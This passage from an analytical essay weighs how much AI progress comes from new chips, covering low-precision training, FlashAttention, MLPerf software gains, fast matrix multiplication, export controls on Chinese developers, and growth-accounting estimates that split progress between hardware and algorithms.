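Developers may not even need to close the gap. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model had a loss gap of more than 1.5 per cent but mostly matched the FP8 model on benchmarks. If the gap has no effect on what a model can do, the developer keeps the whole speed-up. But the benchmarks are too noisy to show whether it has an effect. In Agrusa and colleagues' repeated runs of a single recipe, average coding scores varied by 6 or 7 per cent, which could easily hide the effect of a small loss gap.

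Finishing the run in BF16 looks like a better option than training longer in 4 bits. In Nvidia's test, switching to BF16 after 82 per cent of training matched the loss of the FP8 baseline. If the 4-bit part runs 1.6 times as fast as BF16, the whole run takes 0.82 / 1.6 + 0.18 = 0.69 of the BF16 time, a speed-up of about 1.4. Nvidia followed a similar schedule with its Dory model, training it in NVFP4 for the first three-quarters of its 6 trillion tokens and in BF16 for the rest, which included almost all of the period when the learning rate was being lowered.

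## Progress made without new chips

A developer can combine 4-bit and BF16 training this way only on a chip with 4-bit circuits. Other gains have come from running better software on chips that developers already owned. Some laboratories have also built strong models with limited access to Nvidia's newest chips, or without using them. The larger these gains are, the weaker the driver claim is. They also test the delivery claim, because some of the software needs the circuits of a particular generation.

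### How FlashAttention avoids memory traffic

In the attention step, the model scores each token against the others, uses exponentials to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1 (softmax), and takes a weighted average. A text of N tokens has N² scores, so attention takes a lot of computation for long texts.

Standard software also moves the scores in and out of memory several times. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) timed attention for a GPT-2 model on an A100, using 64 texts of 1,024 tokens and 16 attention heads (parallel copies of the calculation). That makes 1.07 billion scores, which take up 2.1 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. The A100's fast on-chip memory holds only about 21 megabytes, so the chip writes the scores to its main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes out the weights and reads those back for the average. These four transfers move 8.6 gigabytes,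 and the backward pass adds more.

FlashAttention processes the scores in blocks small enough to stay on the chip. Each weight depends on the sum of all the exponentials, and the full sum isn't available until every block has been processed. The software therefore keeps a running sum and corrects it as it goes.

Suppose a token's scores are 2, 1, 4 and 0, and the chip handles them two at a time. To keep the exponentials small, softmax subtracts the largest score from every score. After the first pair, the largest score is 2 and the sum is e⁰ + e⁻¹ = 1.368. The second pair contains a 4, so the software multiplies the old sum by e²⁻⁴ = 0.135 and adds e⁰ + e⁻⁴ = 1.018. The total is 1.203, the same as if the chip had handled all four scores together. The software corrects the partly finished average in the same way, so the method is exact apart from rounding.

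FlashAttention recomputes the attention weights for the backward pass instead of storing them. This adds arithmetic but greatly reduces memory traffic.

| Forward and backward pass on an A100 | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention made attention run 5.7 times as fast, even though it did 13 per cent more arithmetic. The gain for a whole training run was smaller and depended on the software used for comparison. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as common software did, but they trained BERT-large only 15 per cent faster than Nvidia's heavily tuned code, which held the MLPerf speed record. FlashAttention also made it practical to process longer texts. With it, a transformer (the standard design for language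 models) did better than chance for the first time on Path-X, a test with inputs of 16,000 tokens.

These gains needed no new chip, so they count against the claim that new chips drive AI progress. But the chip's design still limits them. Dao and colleagues proved that FlashAttention's memory traffic falls as on-chip memory grows, and that no exact attention method can do fundamentally better across all sizes of on-chip memory. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, describes the speed-ups as modest on older hardware and largest on chips such as Hopper and Blackwell.

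### Rewriting attention for Hopper and Blackwell

The second version of FlashAttention used only 35 per cent of an H100's peak throughput, while well-tuned matrix multiplication used 80 to 90 per cent. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to features of the H100's Hopper design that the software did not use. Hopper's tensor cores can run while other circuits do different work and a separate unit fetches data.

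In a typical 16-bit attention head on an H100, calculating the exponentials takes about half as long as the matrix multiplication. If the chip did one after the other, the tensor cores, which do the multiplication, would be idle a third of the time. FlashAttention-3 works on two blocks of data at once, so the tensor cores multiply for one block while other circuits calculate exponentials for the other. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 teraFLOPS to between 620 and 640. With all its changes, FlashAttention-3 ran the forward pass 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 and reached 740 teraFLOPS, or 75 per cent of the chip's peak.

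Shah and colleagues also wrote an FP8 version of the forward pass, which reached almost 1,200 teraFLOPS. That is 1.6 times the best 16-bit speed rather than double, because the exponentials don't run faster in the shorter format. An A100 has no FP8 circuits, so it can't run this version at full speed. This limitation fits the delivery claim.

Hopper's code doesn't run on Blackwell. According to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used AI programming library, Nvidia replaced Hopper's main matrix instruction with one that keeps its results in a different kind of memory. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues also found in *FlashAttention-4* that the bottleneck had moved because Blackwell sped up matrix arithmetic much more than exponentials. For a block of 128 by 128 scores, the matrix arithmetic dropped from 2,048 clock cycles to 1,024, while the exponentials still took 1,024.

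Zadouri and colleagues reduced the load on the exponential units by calculating 10 to 25 per cent of the exponentials on the ordinary cores with a polynomial. The polynomial is less accurate than the special circuit, but rounding to BF16 removes nearly all of the difference. They also skipped most corrections to the running sum and corrected the total at the end. FlashAttention-4 reached 1,613 teraFLOPS, or 71 per cent of the B200's peak, and was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library.

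So the later versions mostly recovered speed that new chips offered but old software couldn't use. At 35 per cent of peak, an H100 ran attention at about 346 teraFLOPS, not far above the A100's peak of 312. In July 2024, Shah and colleagues published the version that doubled this speed. Nvidia had been selling H100s in volume in 2023, so much of the H100's benefit for attention came well after the chip itself.

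### MLPerf results on the same chip

The MLPerf benchmarks give a broader view because companies submit new results for the same tasks every few months, often on chips they have used before. Nvidia reported that software alone made H100s up to 17 per cent faster at training in six months. Its *Scaling to New Heights* reports a gain of up to 27 per cent in a year for a group of 512 H100s, and its *Peak Training* reports that Hopper chips eventually ran the GPT-3 task 1.3 times as fast as they did when the task was introduced.

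| Chip | Task | Period | Gain per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | training, best result | 6 months | up to 1.17 times |
| H100 | training, 512 chips | 1 year | up to 1.27 times |
| Hopper | training, GPT-3 175B | since the task began | 1.3 times |
| Blackwell | training, Llama 3.1 405B | one round to the next | 1.42 times |
| Blackwell Ultra | inference, DeepSeek-R1 | 6 months | up to 2.7 times |

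Part of Blackwell's training gain depended on the chip's FP4 circuits. Nvidia attributes the gain to general software improvements and a switch to NVFP4, a format that Hopper's tensor cores can't multiply. In the same round, Blackwell chips finished three times as fast as an equal number of Hopper chips had. Dividing 3 by Blackwell's 1.42-fold gain between rounds suggests that they were about 2.1 times as fast in the previous round. On that basis, nearly a third of Blackwell's measured advantage depended on work done after the chip went on sale.

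The largest gain in the table is for inference. Nvidia says its partner Nebius achieved it six months after the first results, on the same type of system with the same power supply. First entries on a new chip tend to leave more room for improvement, so a similar gain every six months is unlikely.

New chips have sped up training more than software has. The H100 was up to 3.1 times as fast as the A100. If a generation lasts two years, software gains of 27 per cent a year compound to a factor of 1.6, about half as much. David Salvator, a director at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that software typically makes an architecture 2 to 2.5 times as fast over its life. That would bring software gains closer to those from a new chip, but not all of them carry over to the next chip, as the FlashAttention rewrites show.

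All of these comparisons come from Nvidia, which has an interest in showing that both its old and new chips are worth buying. The underlying results are public, but "up to" means Nvidia chose the task with the largest gain.

### Utilisation in large training runs

If software had been improving much faster than chips, utilisation should have risen. Published figures for large runs show no such trend.

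| Training run or system | Year | Chips | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | 2019 | one V100 | 30% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% |

Over these six years, the highest utilisation figure is less than twice the lowest, while peak throughput rose far more. A V100 running at 30 per cent of its peak does about 38 trillion useful operations per second, and an H100 at 40 per cent does nearly 400 trillion. Of that tenfold gain, a factor of eight came from the higher peak and 1.3 from better utilisation, so on this measure the chips contributed far more than the software.

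However, this measure understates the contribution of software. The 2019 figure is for a single chip, which never has to wait for data from other chips, whereas Meta had to coordinate 16,000. Without better methods for splitting up the model and overlapping communication with arithmetic, utilisation would have fallen as clusters grew. The figures also exclude the effect of better training methods, which reduce the number of operations a model needs.

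Dan Fu, one of FlashAttention's inventors, gives a much lower figure. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he estimates that training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve only about 20 per cent utilisation, and that inference is often below 10 per cent. Fu leads work on GPU software at Together AI, a cloud company that profits from making chips run faster.

The two figures for Llama 4 probably describe the same speed. Meta trained it in FP8, and the H100's peak speed is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16, so 39 per cent of the BF16 peak is 19.5 per cent of the FP8 peak. DeepSeek-V3 was also trained mostly in FP8, which may also explain its low figure.

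The BF16 figure is better for comparing Llama 4 with older training runs, and the FP8 figure shows how much of the chip's advertised speed Meta left unused. Utilisation can fall even when training gets faster. A developer who moves from BF16 to FP8 and trains 1.4 times as fast would see utilisation fall by 30 per cent when measured against the new peak. Chips can offer more low-precision speed than developers manage to use.

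### Matrix multiplication with fewer multiplications

Software can also try to reduce the arithmetic itself. The ordinary way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969, the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications:

- M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
- M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁
- M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
- M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)
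- M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂
- M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
- M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

Adding and subtracting these products gives the four outputs. For example, the top-right output is M₃ + M₅. The two A₁₁B₂₂ terms cancel, leaving the correct result, A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. The whole method takes 18 additions and subtractions.

The entries can themselves be matrices, so the method can be repeated. One level saves an eighth of the multiplications, and three levels save a third (1 − (7/8)³ = 33 per cent). If the software continues down to single numbers, the number of operations grows as N^2.807 instead of N³.

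AI has recently found methods that need even fewer multiplications. AlphaTensor, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, treats the search for such methods as a game and learns to play it. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for two levels of Strassen's method, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write and improve search programs. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known result for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes it tried and beat it for 14. For 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method with 48 multiplications, which lowers the exponent to about 2.792.

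AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4x4 matrices used complex coefficients, which are awkward for neural networks. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed them. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) then reduced the operations other than the 48 multiplications to 204, mostly additions and subtractions. Two levels of Strassen's original method take 49 multiplications and 198 additions, so the newer method uses one fewer multiplication but six more of the other operations.

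For matrices N numbers wide, the 2026 version takes roughly 7.375 × N^2.792 operations when repeated down to single numbers. The ordinary method takes about 2N³, so the 2026 version does less work once matrices are wider than about 540. But a well-known variant of Strassen's method, with only 15 additions, takes about 6 × N^2.807. The 2026 version needs fewer operations than that variant only for matrices more than a million numbers wide, far larger than any layer in today's models.

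### Why AI chips still multiply the ordinary way

Even Strassen's original saving is hard to turn into a speedup on an AI chip, because the extra additions move a lot of data. Suppose an H100 multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in BF16. At peak speed, the ordinary method takes 1,112 microseconds, and one level of Strassen's method saves an eighth of that, or 139 microseconds. If the software does the 18 additions separately, each one reads two blocks and writes one, which takes about 30 microseconds. All 18 take 541 microseconds, nearly four times the time saved.

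The saving grows faster than the overhead as the matrices get bigger, but on an H100 this simple version breaks even only at a width of about 32,000. The same calculation for a V100 gives about 15,000. The break-even width has risen because tensor-core speed has increased more than memory bandwidth.

Careful software can merge the additions into other steps and avoid much of this traffic. DeepMind reported in 2022 that AlphaTensor's methods for the V100 and Google's TPU v2 multiplied large matrices 10 to 20 per cent faster than the usual methods. That figure covers only matrix multiplication, so the gain for a whole training step would be smaller.

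Low precision also makes the rounding worse. If A₁₁ = 1, A₁₂ = 0, B₁₂ = 1 and B₂₂ = 1,000, the top-right output should be 1. Strassen's method first computes B₁₂ − B₂₂ = −999. BF16 values of that size are 4 apart, so this rounds to −1,000. M₃ is then −1,000, M₅ is 1,000, and the output is 0. The ordinary method multiplies the original numbers and adds the products in FP32, which gives exactly 1. Storing Strassen's sums and differences in a longer format would avoid the error, but the chip would then have to multiply in that format, at half the speed or less.

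Strassen's method also replaces some multiplications with several additions each, which made more sense when multiplication needed more circuitry than addition. On AI chips, multiplication now needs very little. By Dally's figures, even an FP16 multiplier is less than half the size of the FP32 adder that goes with it.

Software also cannot change what happens inside a tensor core. A V100 tensor core does all 64 multiplications of a 4 × 4 product at once, so a method that needs only 48 multiplications would leave a quarter of its multipliers idle and send the extra additions to the ordinary cores, which are much slower. Fast methods can only help when applied to large blocks of the matrices, where the memory problem arises.

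Chips have therefore gained better circuits for the ordinary method of multiplying matrices, but they use little of the mathematical research on faster methods. AlphaEvolve's results support this. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found better ways to cut large matrices into blocks for Google's existing chips, which made one important operation 23 per cent faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent.

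### Chinese developers under export controls

Export controls offer a rough test of how much the newest chips matter. In October 2022, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply. These chips exchange data with other chips more slowly than the A100 and H100 but match their peak speeds in the main AI formats. The government blocked them a year later, and Nvidia then offered the H20, which has high memory bandwidth but only about a seventh of the H100's peak matrix throughput.

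Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, which have Hopper's FP8 circuits. Export controls mainly kept the two companies from freely buying more Hopper chips and, later, from buying Blackwell. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips.

Most of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so the lag of open-weight models is a reasonable guide to how far Chinese models trail. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the same data, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.6, so the comparison doesn't seem to miss a stronger closed Chinese model.

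Four months may be too low an estimate. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used few such simulations, and it warns against applying either result to other skills.

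Later results are less favourable to the open models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the UK and US governments' AI testing centres, found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models lag by six to seven months in cyber skills, with GLM-5.3 the best of them.

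The measured lag in AI progress for a country cut off from the newest chips is much shorter than a chip generation, which lasts about two years. If access to those chips largely determined progress, the lag should be about that long. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute help explain why it is shorter.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
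| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, released five months after GPT-5, came within 2 points of it with about a tenth of the estimated training compute. At 40 per cent utilisation in BF16, 10,000 H800s could do the arithmetic for Kimi K2.5's training in 17 days, and 10,000 A100s, a 2020 design, could do it in 54. A developer could therefore have trained this one model without Hopper chips such as the H800. But developers also need chips for experiments, failed runs and serving users, so the compute used in the final training run understates how much a chip shortage holds them back.

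### Why the lag is hard to interpret

The lag might be longer if Chinese developers really had only older chips. The controls have mainly restricted chip sales, so a Chinese company could rent newer chips in a data centre in another country. US prosecutors have charged people with smuggling Nvidia chips into China, and nobody knows how many got through. Some companies also stocked up early. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. To the extent that Chinese laboratories trained on Blackwell chips abroad or on smuggled ones, their results are weak evidence of how much progress is possible without them.

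Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can save a follower much of the compute that the leader spent. If followers rely on distillation, a short lag would depend on American developers continuing to improve, and it wouldn't show that anyone could advance the frontier on old chips. The Decoder suggested that this might also explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on the hardest hacking tasks, because distillation could copy skills that appear often in another model's answers more easily than rare ones.

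Chinese developers have also had fewer chips overall and usually less money to spend on compute, which lengthens the lag. Some of it would exist even if they could buy a few chips of every new generation, and these effects can't be cleanly separated from the effect of lacking the newest chips. Their record is decent evidence against the strongest form of the claim that new chips drive progress, which holds that developers who can't get a new generation of chips miss all the progress made with it. It doesn't show how much faster they would have progressed with unlimited Blackwell chips.

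It may also be too early to see the full effect. Blackwell reached customers in volume only in late 2024, and models take time to train and release. If the lag keeps growing as more American models come from Blackwell and Rubin clusters, the case that new chips drive AI progress will be stronger than it looked in mid-2026.

China's own chips also complicate the delivery claim. Huawei announced in 2025 that its Ascend 950 would support FP8 and MXFP4, formats its earlier chips couldn't multiply directly. The same year, DeepSeek said it had chosen power-of-two scale factors for the FP8 numbers in DeepSeek-V3.1 to suit the next Chinese chips. This is close to what the delivery claim describes, because a developer changed its number format for chips it expected. But the chips weren't Nvidia's, so export controls could delay the new formats in China without stopping them.

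### Google's separate schedule

Google avoids most of these complications because it has money and its own chips, and faces no export controls. It trained Gemini 2.5 on TPU v5p chips, announced in December 2023. A TPU v5p peaks at 459 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, less than half the H100's peak, and has no FP8 circuits. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.7 in June 2025, within a point of OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. Google made up for the slower chips by using many of them, in groups of up to 8,960 connected by fast links.

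Gemini 3 Pro, which Google also trained on TPUs, had the highest score of any model in the same data when it came out in November 2025. A company can therefore lead without training on Nvidia's chips, and tracking only Nvidia's releases would miss the hardware behind that model. But TPUs also improve with each generation, so Google's success doesn't show that progress can continue without new chips.

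## How much of AI progress is attributed to better chips

Google and the Chinese laboratories stayed near the frontier without Nvidia's newest chips, but their records don't show how much of AI progress comes from better chips. Growth accounting can provide an estimate. Economists use it to divide a country's growth among inputs such as labour and machinery. They attribute the remaining growth, called the Solow residual, to technology.

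For AI, researchers usually divide progress between training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the conventional model as C = A × T, where C is an index of capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Many researchers call the product A × T "effective compute". Training compute is itself a product:

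training compute = number of chips × training time × achieved throughput per chip

Researchers can estimate these three factors from technical reports and chip specifications. They usually can't observe algorithmic efficiency, so they calculate it as the improvement in models that extra compute doesn't explain. Any error in counting compute therefore also distorts the estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

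### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor grew, using models that ranked in the top ten by training compute from 2018 onwards.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |

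Compute is the product of throughput per chip, the number of chips and how long they run, so Epoch AI compares the logarithms of their growth rates to find each factor's share. Throughput per chip accounts for ln 1.41 / (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53), or 27 per cent, of the growth in compute. Developers got the other 73 per cent by using more chips and running them for longer. This is evidence against a strong version of the claim that new chips drive AI progress, although a quarter of the growth is still a lot.

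The three growth rates multiply to about 3.65, less than the 4.17-fold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured directly. The figures differ because many models lack data for at least one factor. Epoch AI also left out utilisation, which had estimates for only 22 models. Utilisation in those models rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, which would account for about 7 per cent of the growth in training compute.

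The shares depend somewhat on which models and years Epoch AI includes. With the top five models instead of the top ten, the number of chips accounts for 48 per cent. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in throughput per chip from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year, which would raise throughput's share to about a third if the other factors stayed the same. This is probably because Nvidia released its first tensor cores in 2017, so a series that starts in 2018 misses part of the jump from ordinary FP32 arithmetic to 16-bit matrix circuits, one of the largest gains from low-precision hardware.

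### If chips had stopped improving

If chips did not improve and the other two factors stayed the same, training compute would grow by 1.69 × 1.53 = 2.59 times a year instead of 3.65. A tenfold increase would then take ln 10 / ln 2.59 = 2.4 years instead of 1.8, or about eight months longer. The delay is about six months if the calculation starts from the directly measured growth of 4.17 times a year. In both cases, each tenfold increase would take about a third longer.

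Developers could avoid the delay by buying more of the old chips, but the number they use would have to grow 2.4-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year. After two years, a developer using only the old chips would need about twice as many chips (1.41², where 1.41 is 2.4 ÷ 1.7) and 1.8 times as much money (1.35²) to match a rival whose chips had kept improving. It would also need more electricity and networking.

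The calculation assumes that the other factors would have grown at the same rate without better chips. They might have grown faster, if developers had bought extra chips to compensate, or slower, if compute had become too expensive to attract investors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models a loop in which more capable AI brings in more money for compute. If that loop is strong, a chip slowdown would also reduce the number of chips bought, so the eight-month estimate is too low.

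### The limit on training time

Training runs can't keep getting longer at the same rate. To release a model on a certain date, a developer can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and methods. If it can't change its chips or methods during a very long run, it misses the improvements that arrive after the run starts.

If chips and methods together improve e^g-fold a year, a training run that lasts d years and ends on a fixed release date has effective compute proportional to d × e^(−gd), which is highest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and computing power per dollar 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

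Because those rates are uncertain, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the limit. It found that training times for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit in about May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

By the same formula, a 12-month run gives only 6 per cent less effective compute than an 8.6-month run, so a developer with another reason to train for a year would lose little. But the extra months bring no gain, so training time stops contributing to growth once runs reach 8.6 months. If chips stopped improving, the best length would rise to 10.9 months, because the developer would have less reason to wait for better ones.

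The table shows what happens to the growth of training compute when one or both of these factors stop growing.

| Factors still growing | Growth in training compute per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput, number of chips and training time | 3.65 times | 1.8 years |
| Number of chips and training time | 2.59 times | 2.4 years |
| Throughput and number of chips | 2.38 times | 2.7 years |
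| Number of chips only | 1.69 times | 4.4 years |

Once training time stops growing, better chips account for 40 per cent of the remaining growth in training compute, up from 27 per cent. If chips then stopped improving, a tenfold increase in compute would be delayed by about 21 months, compared with eight before. Chips could matter more to AI progress after 2027 than they have since 2018, unless developers buy them faster. Epoch AI suggests that developers might do so, either by building clusters more quickly or by spreading a training run across several clusters.

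### From training compute to capability

Effective compute depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as training compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, by multiplying the gains from better hardware, more spending on hardware and better algorithms.

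Epoch AI's three factors multiply to 3.65, so with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.41, which is 14 per cent of that growth on a log scale (ln 1.41 / ln 11). Their share would be 17 per cent if algorithms improved twofold a year and 11 per cent if they improved sixfold. If chips stopped improving and algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would take 13.5 months to grow tenfold instead of 11.6.

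*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how quickly people completed consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with the help of different models. It attributes 56 per cent of the time saved by newer models to greater training compute and the remaining 44 per cent, which compute does not explain, to algorithms. If better chips supplied 27 per cent of the growth in compute, they were responsible for about 15 per cent of the time saved, which is similar to the previous estimate.

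Better chips account for roughly a seventh of recent AI progress under growth accounting. That figure depends on the assumptions that researchers can separate the effects of hardware from those of algorithms and that algorithms would have improved just as fast without more compute.

### How the same advance can count as hardware or algorithms

Researchers often estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, counting only the active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. The formula doesn't include the number of bits per value, so an FP8 operation and a BF16 operation each count as one FLOP, even though the FP8 operation needs a much smaller multiplier and half the data.

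DeepSeek-V3 can illustrate the consequence. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 per cent of its BF16 peak, an H800 performs 396 trillion operations per second, so 2,000 of them would take 50 days to train the model in BF16. Suppose that FP8 makes each step 1.4 times as fast, as in the earlier example of a typical training step. The run then takes 36 days and, if FP8 does no harm, produces an equally good model. (These are round numbers, not DeepSeek's actual schedule.)

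| | Compute measured in operations | Compute measured in H800-days |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 run | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 99,000 |
| FP8 run | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 71,000 |
| Gain credited to hardware | 1.4 times | none |
| Gain credited to algorithms | none | 1.4 times |

If researchers measure compute in operations, the model needs as much as before, so algorithmic efficiency hasn't changed. They attribute the gain to hardware because each chip performs 1.4 times as many operations per second, even though DeepSeek used the same chips. The gain appears as a faster chip or as better utilisation, depending on which of the chip's ratings they use. If researchers measure compute in chip-days, the model needs 29 per cent less on the same hardware, so they attribute the whole gain to algorithms.

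Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a given capability, but suggest the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss as a simple way to measure it. They report that this time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. On a fixed set of chips, this measure would include a gain from switching to FP8 that their definition leaves out, because FP8 speeds up operations without reducing their number.

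With the Mosaic recipe for four-bit training, an 8-billion-parameter model might run each step 1.6 times as fast as in BF16 but need about 45 per cent more tokens to reach the same loss, so training would finish 1.1 times as fast. A researcher who counts operations would record this technical advance as a 1.6-fold improvement in hardware productivity and a 31 per cent fall in algorithmic efficiency.

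The same problem arises with FlashAttention, even though it doesn't change the format. It made attention much faster while doing a little more arithmetic, so counting operations would make it look slightly less efficient than the software it replaced.

Crediting low precision to algorithms instead of chips changes the totals moderately. Growth in throughput per chip of 1.41 times a year compounds to about 11-fold over seven years. If one doubling within that growth came from halving the number of bits, crediting it to algorithms would lower the growth in throughput per chip to 1.28 times a year and its share of compute growth from 27 to 20 per cent.

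Neither method is wrong, because the FP8 gain needed both Hopper's circuits and DeepSeek's recipe, and either would have achieved much less alone. But the choice of method can determine whether low precision supports the claim that new chips drive AI progress. An analyst who counts operations will attribute the gain to chips, while one who counts chip-days will attribute it to research. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) avoids part of the problem by separating the "logical compute" in a scaling law from the efficiency with which hardware and software together supply it. Low precision then counts toward the combined efficiency, so its gain doesn't have to be divided between chips and research.

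### Algorithms that need more compute

The other assumption is that better algorithms and more compute contribute independently. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 times as efficient each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where that gain came from.

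Researchers ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute a small model then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes, such as new activation functions and better ways to encode word order, saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains implied that a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an older design, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens still left the total gain below 100 times.

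Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that one change helped more as compute grew. This was the switch from LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, to transformers. In their fits, the part of the loss that training can reduce falls faster for the transformer, as C^(−0.093), than for the LSTM, as C^(−0.067), where C is compute. By these exponents, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the factor by which a transformer needs less compute to reach the same loss.

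The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small training runs, but the older one wastes more compute as runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the gain from switching to the newer rule and did not measure it experimentally.

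| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the logarithm of the total. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, improvements outside the study or errors in the fit could explain the gap.

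If this is right, much of what researchers call algorithmic progress wouldn't have happened without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ operations would have gained perhaps 20-fold from algorithmic progress, while one that followed the largest runs gained thousands-fold. Slower chips would then hold back progress both by slowing the growth of compute and by reducing the benefit from methods that developers already had.

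Suppose 88 per cent of algorithmic gains resulted from compute growth. Better chips supplied 27 per cent of that growth, so their share of all progress would rise from 14 to about 25 per cent. This is a rough upper limit for the effect, because the algorithmic gains also required inventions such as the transformer.

These numbers are extrapolated from much smaller experiments. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100s. The largest run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, while the 2023 figure is for 1.3 × 10²², about 65,000 times as much. Over a range that wide, a small error in either exponent changes the result greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the fit fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to nearly 36,000. The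 two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so the finding that a few changes dominate is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.
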